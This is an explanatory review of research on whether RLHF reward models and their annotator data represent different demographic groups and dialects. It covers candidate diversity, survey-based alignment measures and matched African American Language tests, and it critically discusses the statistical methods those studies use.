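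Zhang and colleagues did this by surveying 15,000 people, separate from the annotators of the dataset they later released. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and chose among four responses to each. One response was Llama's default answer. The researchers selected the other three by hand so that two leaned towards opposite values and one was balanced.

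Most of the prompts used two contrasts that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. Traditional values stress religion, family ties and respect for authority, while secular-rational values stress reason and openness to social change. Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress personal autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions. On the first contrast, a secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. The second used the same scale, with self-expression at 1 and survival at 0. A person's score on each contrast was the average of their choices.

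The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to judge how each answer compared with the balanced response. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The team took the lowest model score on each contrast and found that only 41% of the people scored at least that high on both.

Many of the other 59%, whose scores fell outside the models' range, must often have been content with Llama's default answer. The scores leave out every case in which a participant chose that answer, because it usually leaned the same way as the models and would have skewed the options. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

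The exclusion also means that each score is based on few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned one of the two contrasts, or seven for each if they were evenly split. For an average American, fewer than three of those seven remain. Scores based on so few choices would vary widely even if people chose at random, and random choices would also average out at "balanced". The models' scores are averages over all the prompts. Some of the difference between varied people and uniform models is therefore probably noise, and asking the same people again would show how much.

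Zhang and colleagues also measured candidate coverage, which doesn't depend on these personal scores. Developers usually generate candidates independently, using a setting called temperature to control how randomly the model chooses words. With four candidates per prompt, at least one expressed traditional values for 15% of prompts and at least one expressed survival values for 30%, averaged across models. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase the variety of values.

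The researchers then asked a model to write all four responses together and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction named neither. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent responses all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When the model wrote four together, one suggested that the user might need a break, and another recommended spending just five minutes on the task.

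Generating more independent candidates would be a poor substitute. If each response has the same probability p of expressing traditional values, the coverage of n responses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If four responses give 15% coverage, p is about 4%, and reaching 60% would take 23 responses per prompt. It would take even more if some prompts almost never produced a traditional response.

### Why balancing the annotators cannot supply missing candidates

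The Bradley–Terry formula explains why more annotators do not help. Suppose a reward model scores each response as a × warmth + b × faith, where training has to find a and b. The difference between two scores is then

d = a × (difference in warmth) + b × (difference in faith).

If both candidates are secular in every comparison, the difference in faith is always 0, so b has no effect on any predicted choice and every value of b fits the data equally well, whoever made the choices. A real reward model is far more complicated, but it would learn just as little about religious responses from such data. Hiring more annotators who are religious would only add more choices between secular replies, from which the model could learn other preferences, such as a preference for shorter replies.

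Zhang and colleagues ran what amounts to an extreme test of this. They took prompts from PRISM and had a GPT-4o judge always choose the response closest to one set of values, as if all the annotators wanted the same thing. They then trained Llama models on these choices and measured the win rate, which is how often the judge found the trained model's responses closer to those values than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference on this measure. The table shows the results for the smaller Llama model with direct preference optimisation.

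| Values the judge preferred | Independent candidates from one model | Original PRISM candidates from 21 models | Candidates from one model, written to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

This group made up all of the annotators, yet the model learned little about traditional values until the candidates differed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods cannot learn such preferences from PRISM's candidates. That is slightly too strong, since the original candidates did move the model somewhat towards survival values. Still, across four sets of values, four training methods and two model sizes, the candidates written to differ gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases.

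The same judge made the choices and scored the results, and it matched the researchers' own labels in only 78% to 86% of test cases. The high win rates may therefore partly show that the model learned the judge's idea of tradition. This problem affects all three columns, so it probably does not explain the differences between them.

Missing candidate replies are a particular problem for an audit because they do not lower the agreement rate. A reward model could reach the ceiling for religious annotators by agreeing with 75% of their choices between secular replies, even if it would score a religious reply far too low. When a developer adds religious replies, annotators can disagree about faith, and a single shared score can match only one group's preference. Agreement may then fall because the better data reveal an existing conflict loss.

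### The Community Alignment dataset

After these experiments, Zhang and colleagues collected a new dataset, Community Alignment, in two waves in 2025. Its annotators live in the same five countries as the survey participants. For opening prompts, one Llama model wrote three candidate responses together so that they would differ, then added its default response as the fourth. For later turns, it wrote all four together.

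| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The PRISM figure is lower than the number of pairs that Sana and colleagues extracted because it counts each choice among several responses once. Community Alignment is much more useful for estimating ceilings because it has prompts with ten or more annotators. Its annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which can help an auditor distinguish a difference in values from a misunderstanding.

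The full sample is far from representative. In India, 69% of the annotators were men, 74% were under 35 and only 4% were 55 or older. About four in five had completed a degree. The recruiting company required annotators in every country to know some English, because the instructions and explanations were in English, so people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese are still missing. Annotators over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video call.

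To reduce the imbalance, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people whose mix of ages, genders and ethnicities is close to the targets for each country. They could not balance education, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative. Their margin of five percentage points is also large relative to small groups. For example, people aged 55 and over are 5.9% of the Indian subset. The target for this group could be as high as 10.9% and still be within the margin, which would give a representation ratio of 0.54.

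Some subjects are missing as well. The researchers had Llama write the 1,146 English prompts that many annotators share, and told it to avoid health, politics and human rights, among other subjects. Hired translators then put these prompts into the other languages, so the Hindi versions may not be what Hindi speakers would ask. Prompts that annotators wrote themselves, with instructions to discuss something that mattered to them, fill part of the gap.

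One model determines what counts as diverse values in the candidate responses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method only on the two contrasts from the World Values Survey. Even on those, four in ten everyday prompts still had no traditional response. People within each country also differed on these contrasts much more than the countries differed from one another, so an auditor who compares only Brazil with France could miss the disagreement that the candidates reveal.

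### What representation is for

A representation ratio depends on the target population, which depends on why the developer is asking annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of the annotator's role, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Evidence can be about facts or about a community's preferences, and the two require different annotators.

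| Account | What annotators do | Whose views the data should reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for | The designers |
| Evidence about facts | Report what they know, such as which remarks cause harm | People with relevant knowledge or experience |
| Evidence about preferences | Show what a community wants | That community, in proportion |
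| Authority | Help decide how the system should behave | The general population, through a random and representative sample |

Suppose a developer hires 400 annotators, and a religious minority makes up 5% of the public. The developer needs no particular number of annotators from the minority under the extension account, only annotators who will choose as the designers would. The developer might want 100 members of the minority to find out which jokes insult their faith, because outsiders may not notice. A proportionate 20 would be enough to estimate what the public prefers. The authority account also suggests about 20, but the developer would have to select them at random. Coyne notes that some people think small minorities should have more influence than their numbers give them.

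An audit by group also gathers evidence about preferences, but it needs a precise result for each group as well as for the public as a whole. That could take 220 members of the minority, as in the earlier calculation for a gap of 4 points. A panel that represents the public well can include too few of them for such an audit.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They offered work mainly to applicants who agreed with them often enough, which makes sense for that purpose but would defeat an attempt to learn what the public wants. Coyne classes HH-RLHF as evidence because Anthropic mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves. A low representation ratio is therefore a weaker criticism of InstructGPT's data than of HH-RLHF's, although one can still object to OpenAI's choice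 of purpose.

The authority account is the most demanding for a developer, because annotators have authority only if the developer accepts their decisions even when it disagrees with them. Coyne warns that a company could advertise its annotators as representatives of the public while keeping control, and so appear to pass on responsibility that it still holds. One way to keep control is to choose the candidate responses that annotators compare. Annotators then have limited power, however fairly they were selected, like an assembly that can vote only on motions drafted by others.

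The accounts also help to decide whether to sample users or the wider public. For Community Alignment, the researchers tried to match the people who use generative AI in each country, whereas their YouGov survey matched the adult population. Current users are a reasonable group to sample for evidence about what customers want, but their preferences are a poor source of authority for a chatbot's behaviour if that behaviour also affects people who never use it.

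When an AI judge makes the comparisons from written principles, an auditor can ask who chose the principles. Coyne regards the choice as extension if the designers wrote them. Sana and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. This process produced 75 principles. An auditor could calculate representation ratios for the participants, their statements and their votes.

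## How often reward models agree with each group's own choices

An auditor can compare a reward model's scores with people's choices between chatbot responses, using a dataset such as PRISM, or with their answers to a public opinion survey. With a survey, the auditor has the model score every possible answer to a question, then checks how closely the scores match a group's answers. Each approach has one main study of reward models. Both studies are from 2025 and tested only openly available models.

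### Nine reward models and the PRISM ratings

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, audited nine reward models with the ratings that PRISM participants gave to chatbot responses. They paired each response with every other response to the same prompt, so four responses make six pairs. They pooled each group's pairs to calculate its agreement rate, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest group rates for each of nine attributes. The table shows four of these attributes, with medians and counts from the audit's full results.

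| Attribute | Groups compared | Range of gaps across the nine models, in points | Median gap | Models with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 0.8–5.6 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Location | 9 | 2.7–8.1 | 5.8 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 3.5–8.4 | 6.0 | 9 |
| Religion | 10 | 7.8–16.1 | 10.1 | 8 |

The p-value is the probability that chance would produce differences at least as large as those observed if all the groups had the same true agreement rate. Testing each of nine models on each of nine attributes gave 81 p-values, and 58 were below 0.05. Chance alone should give about four. Li and colleagues conclude that reward models are generally unfair across groups, and that location, ethnicity and religion matter most.

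### Why the widest gaps are the least certain

Larger gaps don't always have smaller p-values. RISE-Judge, a model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, had a religion gap of 10.1 points with a p-value of 0.22, which is no evidence of a difference, while its gender gap of only 1.0 point had a p-value of 0.047. FsfairX had an ethnicity gap of 5.8 points with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹.

This is because the gap and the test depend on different people. The gap uses only the two most extreme groups, and small groups are the most likely to be extreme. PRISM's religious groups include 3 Sikhs, 5 Hindus, 6 followers of folk religions and 10 Buddhists, alongside 458 Christians and 711 non-religious people. If a reward model agrees with two of the Sikhs 65% of the time and with the third 35% of the time, the rate for Sikhs is 55%. The third person has lowered the rate by 10 points, which could create a gap of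 that size between groups. The test weights each group by its number of comparisons, so it mostly reflects the Christians and the non-religious people. Li and colleagues left out categories that were too mixed or too small for reliable p-values, such as the single participant from Oceania, but they kept the three Sikhs.

Pearson's chi-squared test also assumes that every comparison is independent. Li and colleagues applied it to all of a group's comparisons pooled together, although each participant supplied about 41 on average, judging by the number that Sana and colleagues extracted from the same dataset. The six pairs from one set of four responses are not independent either, because a model that scores one response far too high can get three of them wrong at once.

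The table gives two sets of rough estimates of the average gap that chance would produce if all groups had the same true average agreement rate of 65% and everyone made 41 comparisons. The first set assumes that the model agrees equally well with every individual, and the second assumes that individuals' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Attribute | People in the smallest group | Median gap in the audit | Chance gap if individuals are alike | Chance gap if individuals differ |
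|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 20 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Location | 43 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Religion | 3 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 13 |

The gaps between religious groups are the widest, but the evidence that they reflect group differences is the weakest. Chance would produce a gap of about 7.5 points even if individuals did not differ, and modest variation between individuals would account for the median gap of 10.1 points. The evidence is strongest for location, because the smallest group has 43 people and the median gap is well above what chance would produce with or without that variation.

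That much variation between individuals would also make the test statistic nearly three times too large. Correcting it would raise the p-value for the audit's widest gap (16.1 points, for religion in a model called LDL-Reward) from 0.0002 to roughly 0.3. The p-value for location in FsfairX would rise from about 10⁻¹⁷ to about 0.00003, which is still strong evidence.

The standard deviation of 10 points is an assumption, since Li and colleagues do not report how much agreement varies between individuals. Anyone with the public data could avoid the assumption by shuffling the group labels among participants, as Shamsaie and Modarressi did with accent labels. Because the same few people determine the religion gap in all nine models, finding a wide gap in every model is little reassurance that it isn't due to chance.

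### What an agreement gap leaves open

Li and colleagues report how far apart the groups are, but not the agreement rates. Their chart shows only each group's deviation from the average. A gap of 6 points could mean rates of 70% and 64%, or of 56% and 50%, in which case the model would be useless for the worse-served group.

They also did not estimate ceilings, which is not possible with PRISM, so the audit cannot show why a group's rate is low. Another part of the study suggests that groups do want somewhat different things. The importance that PRISM participants gave to qualities such as creativity and safety differed most by religion, location and ethnicity, which are also the attributes that stand out in the audit. Black participants, for example, gave more weight to creativity, diversity and personalisation. Conflict loss would produce this pattern, but Chen and colleagues found that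 the same stated ratings did not help to predict which responses people preferred.

Participants wrote their own prompts, so some groups may have faced closer choices than others. Groups may also have used the rating scale differently. The average rating was 71 out of 100 among participants in Africa and 61 among those in the Middle East. If people who give high ratings place most responses close together near the top of the scale, small errors in placing the slider will determine more of their choices, and every reward model will agree with them less often.

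In the audit, a pair rated 71 and 70 counts as much as one rated 90 and 10. An auditor can test whether this affects the results by leaving out pairs with nearly equal ratings. When two ratings are equal, the audit treats the second response as the chosen one, so agreement on that pair depends on the order in which the responses are listed. Sana and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only pairs with different ratings.

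Besides measuring agreement rates, Li and colleagues ran a test that needs no human choices. They asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, in no more than 50 words, and had reward models score the answers. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.3, compared with −6.9 for a Christian, −7.1 for a Muslim and −7.2 for a Buddhist. The questions were the same for every group, so the averages are comparable. However, the reward models scored a language model's imitation of each group, and real Buddhists, for example, might reject both the answers and the stereotype behind them.

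A check on a second dataset gives even weaker evidence. Public statements about civic values from Italy scored 2.2 on average and those from Australia scored 0.6, which Li and colleagues take as support for a geographic bias. The scores are not comparable, because the statements were different texts from different institutions.

### Turning scores into survey answers

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because everyone answers the same questions and each group's answers come from many people. Yang used 493 questions from the American Trends Panel, a survey by the Pew Research Center, with answers from 60 demographic groups. A reward model cannot fill in a questionnaire, but it can score any text. Yang gave each of seven reward models a question, the list of possible answers and one of those answers, then repeated this until every answer had a score. The scores become an opinion distribution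 through the formula

P(answer) = exp(score of that answer) / sum of exp(score) over all the answers.

If two answers score 1.4 and 1.0, the model's distribution is 60% and 40%. The group's distribution is the share of its members who gave each answer.

To compare the two distributions, Yang adapted a measure from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*:

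alignment = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)].

N is the number of answers. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability one step along the scale of answers gives a distance of 1. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-answer scale that ends in "not at all", a model that puts all its probability on the next answer, "a fair amount", has an alignment of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and a model that puts it all on "not at all" has an alignment of 0. For PRISM, where the responses have no natural order, Yang used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores how far apart the answers are.

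On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the reward model Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia-7B. Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups, but the order of the groups was more stable across models. Yang ranked the groups by alignment for each model and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On the Pew questions, the average correlation between models was 0.67.

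The models aligned most closely with people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Yang considers the similar ranking of groups across models more worrying than the differences in overall alignment, because it suggests that the same groups are at a disadvantage whichever reward model a developer picks.

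The claim that all reward models favour the same groups holds for income and political party but hardly for ethnicity. The models ranked income groups in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.91), and political parties too (0.83), but the correlation was only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. On PRISM, the correlations within attributes ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

Yang also tried to steer the models by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as an instruction to answer like someone whose highest level of education is a high school diploma. Three versions of this sentence had small effects, and most models matched a group better without one. The models showed no common pattern in tests for stereotypes. When a question gave too little information to say who had committed a crime, Beaver never preferred the answer "unknown", while a smaller Pythia model tended to prefer it. In a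 second test, two of the seven models, UltraRM and LLM-Blender, favoured stereotyped sentences over their opposites.

### How an indifferent model gets a high score

The alignment measure is hard to interpret because it can give a higher score to a reward model with no preference than to one that favours the majority's answer. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 between two answers. A model that scores both answers alike gives each a probability of 50%, which is 10 points from the group's split, so its alignment is 0.90. A model that gives the majority's answer 95% is 35 points away, so its alignment is 0.65.

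The first model is indifferent and has learned nothing about what the group thinks. The second has learned which answer is more popular, and an audit of choices would find that it agrees with 60% of the group, the highest agreement possible. The two measures rank the models in opposite orders. The Jensen–Shannon distance gives nearly the same result, with about 0.91 for the first model and 0.63 for the second.

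Alignment also depends on how far apart a model's scores are, even when their order stays the same. With scores of 1.4 and 1.0, the model matches the 60–40 group almost perfectly. Multiplying both scores by ten changes the distribution to 98% and 2% and lowers the alignment to 0.62, but leaves every agreement rate unchanged. Beaver's alignment may therefore be lower than Pythia-7B's (0.732 versus 0.930) partly because Beaver's scores are more spread out. A high alignment figure does not show that a model would make a good substitute for the people surveyed.

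The measure is still useful for some purposes. If a chatbot is supposed to give answers in proportion to public opinion, a 95% share for one side of a 60–40 question is a failure. But a reward model is supposed to indicate to the language model which response people prefer.

### What the 2023 study found, and a simpler explanation

Santurkar and colleagues developed the measure for language models, which produce probabilities directly. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 Pew questions in multiple-choice form, and treated the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters as its opinion distribution. On average, each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the general population than any model was. Most models were about as far from the general population as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

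Models trained only to predict internet text aligned most closely with people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models with further training, including training on human feedback, aligned more closely with liberal, well-educated and well-off people. The table shows alignment with four groups for ada, a model of the first kind, and text-davinci-003, a later model trained on human feedback.

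| Group | ada | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |

The order of the groups reverses, and this result became well known. But alignment fell for all four groups, by 0.08 to 0.15, and each fall was larger than any difference between groups in either column. Santurkar and colleagues attributed the general decline to the later model's certainty. It typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one answer, and its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. It had adopted the most common views of liberals and moderates and lost the disagreement within those groups. Someone who checked only whether it chose the most popular answer would have called it highly representative of Democrats.

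The groups that the models matched best resembled InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young and educated. Almost none of those contractors were over 65, an age group that all nine models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this does not prove a connection, because OpenAI had not disclosed who produced the data for the models they tested.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offer a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 language models. Many models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. To remove this bias, the researchers asked each question with the answers in many different orders and averaged the results. The models trained only to predict text then gave all the answers almost equal probability,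 whatever the question.

Nearly everybody in the census data answers no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, but these models' answers were split almost evenly between yes and no. The answers of models with further training varied more between questions, but were still closer to an even spread than to the answers of the population of the United States or any single state. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

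If a model's answers are close to an even spread, the group it matches best is the one whose own answers are most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census questions, in the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues used in 2023, and in two international surveys. In the Pew data, people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics have the most evenly divided answers among the income, political and religious groups, and the 2023 study had named them as best represented. People over 65 and widowed people have the least evenly divided answers among the age and marital status groups, and the same study had named them as poorly represented. The alignment figures may therefore reflect how evenly each group's answers are divided more than they reflect differences in whose views the models capture.

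In Yang's ranking, the reward models also favoured people with low incomes and did badly with people at the political extremes, who are probably more united in their answers. A shared tendency towards evenly spread scores would produce similar rankings in all seven models, even if none of them had learned one group's opinions. Yang's method avoids the preference for the letter A because the reward model scores the full text of each answer. In a trial with one question, changing the format did not significantly change the ranking of the answers. But Yang does not report how the groups would rank for a model that scored every answer alike. Comparing that ranking with the real ones would show how much of the 0.67 correlation is not explained by evenly spread scores.

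### Language models since 2023

Newer language models show smaller gaps between groups on the same survey. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) had five models state what share of people would choose each answer, instead of reading probabilities from answer letters. On a scale from 0 to 100, average alignment was 85.1 for people aged 18 to 29 and 82.7 for those aged 65 and over, while Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 and 92.1. Claude's widest gap was by education, from 88.8 for people who had not finished high school to 93.7 for those with some college. However, estimating public opinion is a different task from expressing an opinion, and a model could estimate well while giving every user the same one-sided reply.

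*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) looks beyond American opinion polls and finds that language models match or overstate the opinions of only a few countries and match most others poorly. Asking questions in the language of a country's original questionnaire brought the models' answers closer to that country's opinions, and worked better than existing steering methods. That is more encouraging than Yang's result for reward models, where describing the person in English had almost no useful effect.

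*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared language models with people on 25 judgments of what counts as reasonable in law. A model's answer to any single question was rarely linked strongly to one group's answer, but small differences in the same direction added up over the whole set. Models from different families were closer to the same groups, much as Yang found for reward models.

Reward models differ from one another in ways that demographic comparisons can miss. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively more weight to words about achievement and independence,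 such as "freedom". The difference appeared even between two models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. Audit results for one reward model may therefore be a poor guide to another, even if the same annotators supplied the choices.

### Why the two methods can name different groups

An agreement rate and a survey alignment score can rank different groups as best served, even with the same people, questions and reward model. Suppose group A favours an answer 55 to 45 and group B favours the same answer 80 to 20. The table compares a reward model that gives the popular answer 51% with one that gives it 95%.

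| | Group A (55–45) | Group B (80–20) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment when the model gives the popular answer 51% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Alignment when the model gives the popular answer 95% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Agreement rate with either model | 55% | 80% |

The first model serves A better according to the survey method, but B better according to the agreement rate. Agreement rates favour united groups because a model can reach a higher maximum agreement with them. Alignment favours divided groups when the model's scores are close together, and united groups when the scores are far apart and the group's more popular answer scores higher. The actual reward models in this example serve both groups equally well in the sense that they rank each group's more popular answer first.

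The two studies use different formulas, and none of Yang's seven reward models is among the nine that Li and colleagues audited. Pew surveyed Americans' views on subjects such as politics, science and personal relationships, while PRISM participants from many countries judged how well a chatbot had replied to them. A person can share a chatbot's opinion on immigration and still dislike its long answers. Reward models also learn from full responses to users' requests, so a model's score for the bare words "a very good thing" may not predict how it would score a paragraph arguing for that view.

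A few extra figures would make the methods easier to reconcile. Survey studies can report how often a model's top-scoring answer is also the group's most common one. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) does this for language models, alongside the distance between distributions. Survey studies can also subtract the alignment that an indifferent model would get, which is 0.95 for group A and 0.70 for group B. Studies that use agreement rates can report the shortfall from the ceiling instead. Neither group in the example has a shortfall, so the 25-point gap comes entirely from differences in how much members disagree within each group.

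## Tests that change only the dialect or the person shown

Koenecke and colleagues compared recordings of Black and white speakers saying identical phrases and showed that the gap in error rates came mainly from how recognisers handle sound. Auditors of reward models can run a similar test by changing a text's dialect, keeping its meaning the same, and checking whether its score changes. Unlike an audit of agreement with a group's own choices, this test doesn't need annotators from that group, only two versions of each text.

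Such a test can answer three questions, and each needs its own comparison.

| Question | What the auditor puts into AAL | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rank responses less accurately in AAL? | The prompt and both responses | How often the better response scores higher in each dialect |
| Does it score AAL lower? | One copy of a response | The scores of the two copies |
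| Does it favour replies in another dialect? | The prompt and one copy of the reply | The scores of the two replies to the AAL prompt |

A reward model can score AAL lower without being less accurate at ranking responses in it. Suppose a model takes one point off every response in AAL. If both responses to a prompt are in AAL, both lose a point, so their ranking and the model's accuracy stay the same. A chatbot trained on these scores would still learn to avoid AAL, because its AAL responses would score lower than its others. Another model might score the two dialects equally on average but rank a worse response above a better one more often in AAL.

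### Seventeen reward models and a translated benchmark

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, asked all three questions about 17 openly available reward models. They started from RewardBench, where every item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They removed items containing programming code, which translation would break, and kept 1,843. Software then rewrote the prompts and responses in AAL by rule. Ten rules change grammar, for instance by dropping "is" from "What is identity theft?". Ten more change spelling to reflect pronunciation.

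On the original texts, the models' accuracy ranged from 70% to 89%. All 17 did worse on the translations, by 1 to 7 points. The drop averaged 4 points, from about 78% to 74%, and was statistically significant for 12 models.

Every model also scored the translated responses lower than the originals. Mire and colleagues report the gap as an effect size, the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 and averaged 0.68. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.68 means the standard English version scores higher in about three pairs out of four.

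For the third question, they gave the models an AAL prompt with the same reply in AAL and in standard English. All 17 models scored the standard English reply higher, with an average effect of 0.57. The average was 0.62 after a standard English prompt, so the dialect of the prompt made little difference. These comparisons are also the soundest evidence that the models score translated AAL lower, because reward model scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

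### The mixed results on AAL that people wrote

Mire and colleagues repeated the scoring test on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts and no longer found a consistent preference for standard English. Most of these pairs began as tweets in AAL, which crowd workers rewrote in standard English. The other 346 came from online sources and transcribed speech. In the table, a model counts as preferring a dialect only if the difference was statistically significant.

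| | Translated by rule | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Models that scored standard English higher | 17 | 6 |
| Models that scored AAL higher | 0 | 9 |
| Models with no significant difference | 0 | 2 |
| Range of effect sizes (positive favours standard English) | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Average effect size | 0.68 | −0.07 |

The three models with the strongest preference for AAL were all language models trained with direct preference optimisation. Their score for a text is how much more probable preference training made it.

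In a second analysis, Mire and colleagues used a classifier to rate how closely each human-written text resembled AAL, then checked whether more AAL-like texts scored higher or lower. They scored lower with nine models and higher with eight. Mire and colleagues see this as partly linking the two sets of results, but nine to eight is close to an even split. The analysis also compares texts on different subjects, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dialect as a matched test would.

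They give the human-written pairs less weight because tweets are unlike chatbot responses and because the pairs have no prompts, so the team had to leave the prompt empty. Both objections are fair, and nobody knows how an empty prompt affects the scores. But the two sets also differ in which version came first. Software made the benchmark's AAL versions by altering standard English texts, while most of the human-written pairs began as AAL texts that somebody else reworded. A reward model that simply preferred original texts to altered ones would favour standard English in the benchmark and AAL in the tweets, roughly as these models did.

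A better test would have AAL speakers write responses to real prompts and other people rewrite them in standard English, and would then repeat this in the other direction. Mire and colleagues call for human-written pairs in the usual format of a prompt with two responses. The existing human-written pairs also leave the question about accuracy open, because none of them has a better and a worse response.

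### Why one model chose "1234"

One prompt in the benchmark is "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" The better response politely declines to give out private information, and the worse one is "1234". A model called Matter-0.1 scored the refusal higher. When the prompt was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model scored "1234" higher.

The rules altered the refusal in several places, including turning "the owner of the device" into "deh owner of deh device", but had nothing to alter in "1234". Suppose the refusal originally scored 2.0 and "1234" scored 1.5. If the altered words lowered the refusal's score by 0.6, the ranking would flip, even if the model handled the question itself just as well in AAL.

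A general penalty for altered text could therefore cause part of the 4-point drop in accuracy, through items where the better response is longer. It would also correct the model's choice on some items where the worse response is longer. An auditor could check whether the flips are concentrated among items where the better response has more altered words.

Translating only the prompt would avoid the problem, because the two responses would not change. It would also be closer to ordinary use, since someone who writes to a chatbot in AAL will usually get a reply in standard English. Mire and colleagues compared scores across mixed dialects, but they measured accuracy only after translating the prompt and both responses.

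### What the carried-over answers measure

Mire and colleagues reused the benchmark's labels for the translated responses, assuming that translation does not change which response is better. They did not ask AAL speakers which of the translated responses they preferred. Some of the labels came from human annotators. Others came from pairing a strong language model's response with a weak model's and counting the strong model's as better.

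The drop in accuracy therefore measures how consistently a model ranks the same content in two dialects, but not whose preferences the model captures. A reward model that ignored dialect would show no drop, even if it disagreed with most AAL speakers about what makes a good answer. A matched test can reveal learning loss, such as misreading a dialect, but not conflict loss, because it assumes everyone wants the same response.

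The assumption is safe for some items. The answer to 45 divided by 9 does not depend on anyone's dialect, and few people would argue that a chatbot should make up a PIN. The assumption is less safe when the responses differ in tone or in the kind of advice they give.

Asking AAL speakers to label the translated pairs would be practical. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) collected 8,654 judgments from 228 Black Americans, who rated text by language models for qualities such as coherence and offensiveness. Five labels for each of the 1,843 pairs would take only slightly more, 9,215 judgments. Researchers could then measure the reward model's agreement with AAL speakers instead of its accuracy, and estimate the ceiling. The labels would also show where the translation had garbled the better response so badly that AAL speakers would reject it too.

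### Dialect or unusual spelling

Rule-based translation is quick and repeatable, and AAL speakers have checked the rules. AAL speakers from Atlanta's Black community judged individual changes within sentences for *VALUE* (2022), which produced the grammar rules. Mire and colleagues report that, for each rule they used, two or more of the three judges accepted at least 91.4% of the changes. Unanimous approval exceeded 70% for only seven of the project's 11 types of change. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the output of the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

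Even if each change has a 95% chance of being right, a response with 20 changes has only a 36% chance of containing no mistake. Some of the converted responses are hard to read in any dialect. The correct answer to the division problem became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and one model then preferred the wrong answer, "22.5". The rules also produced "divusity" for "diversity" and "ufenize" for "euthanize". Most of the AAL features that linguists counted in the speech audit were features of pronunciation, which largely disappear when people type with ordinary spelling.

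The dialect classifier's scores also suggest that the translations were unconvincing. On average, it gave the better responses a 6% probability of being AAL before translation and 10% afterwards, compared with 39% for the AAL texts that people wrote. The classifier was trained on tweets, so it may be less accurate on long, formal answers.

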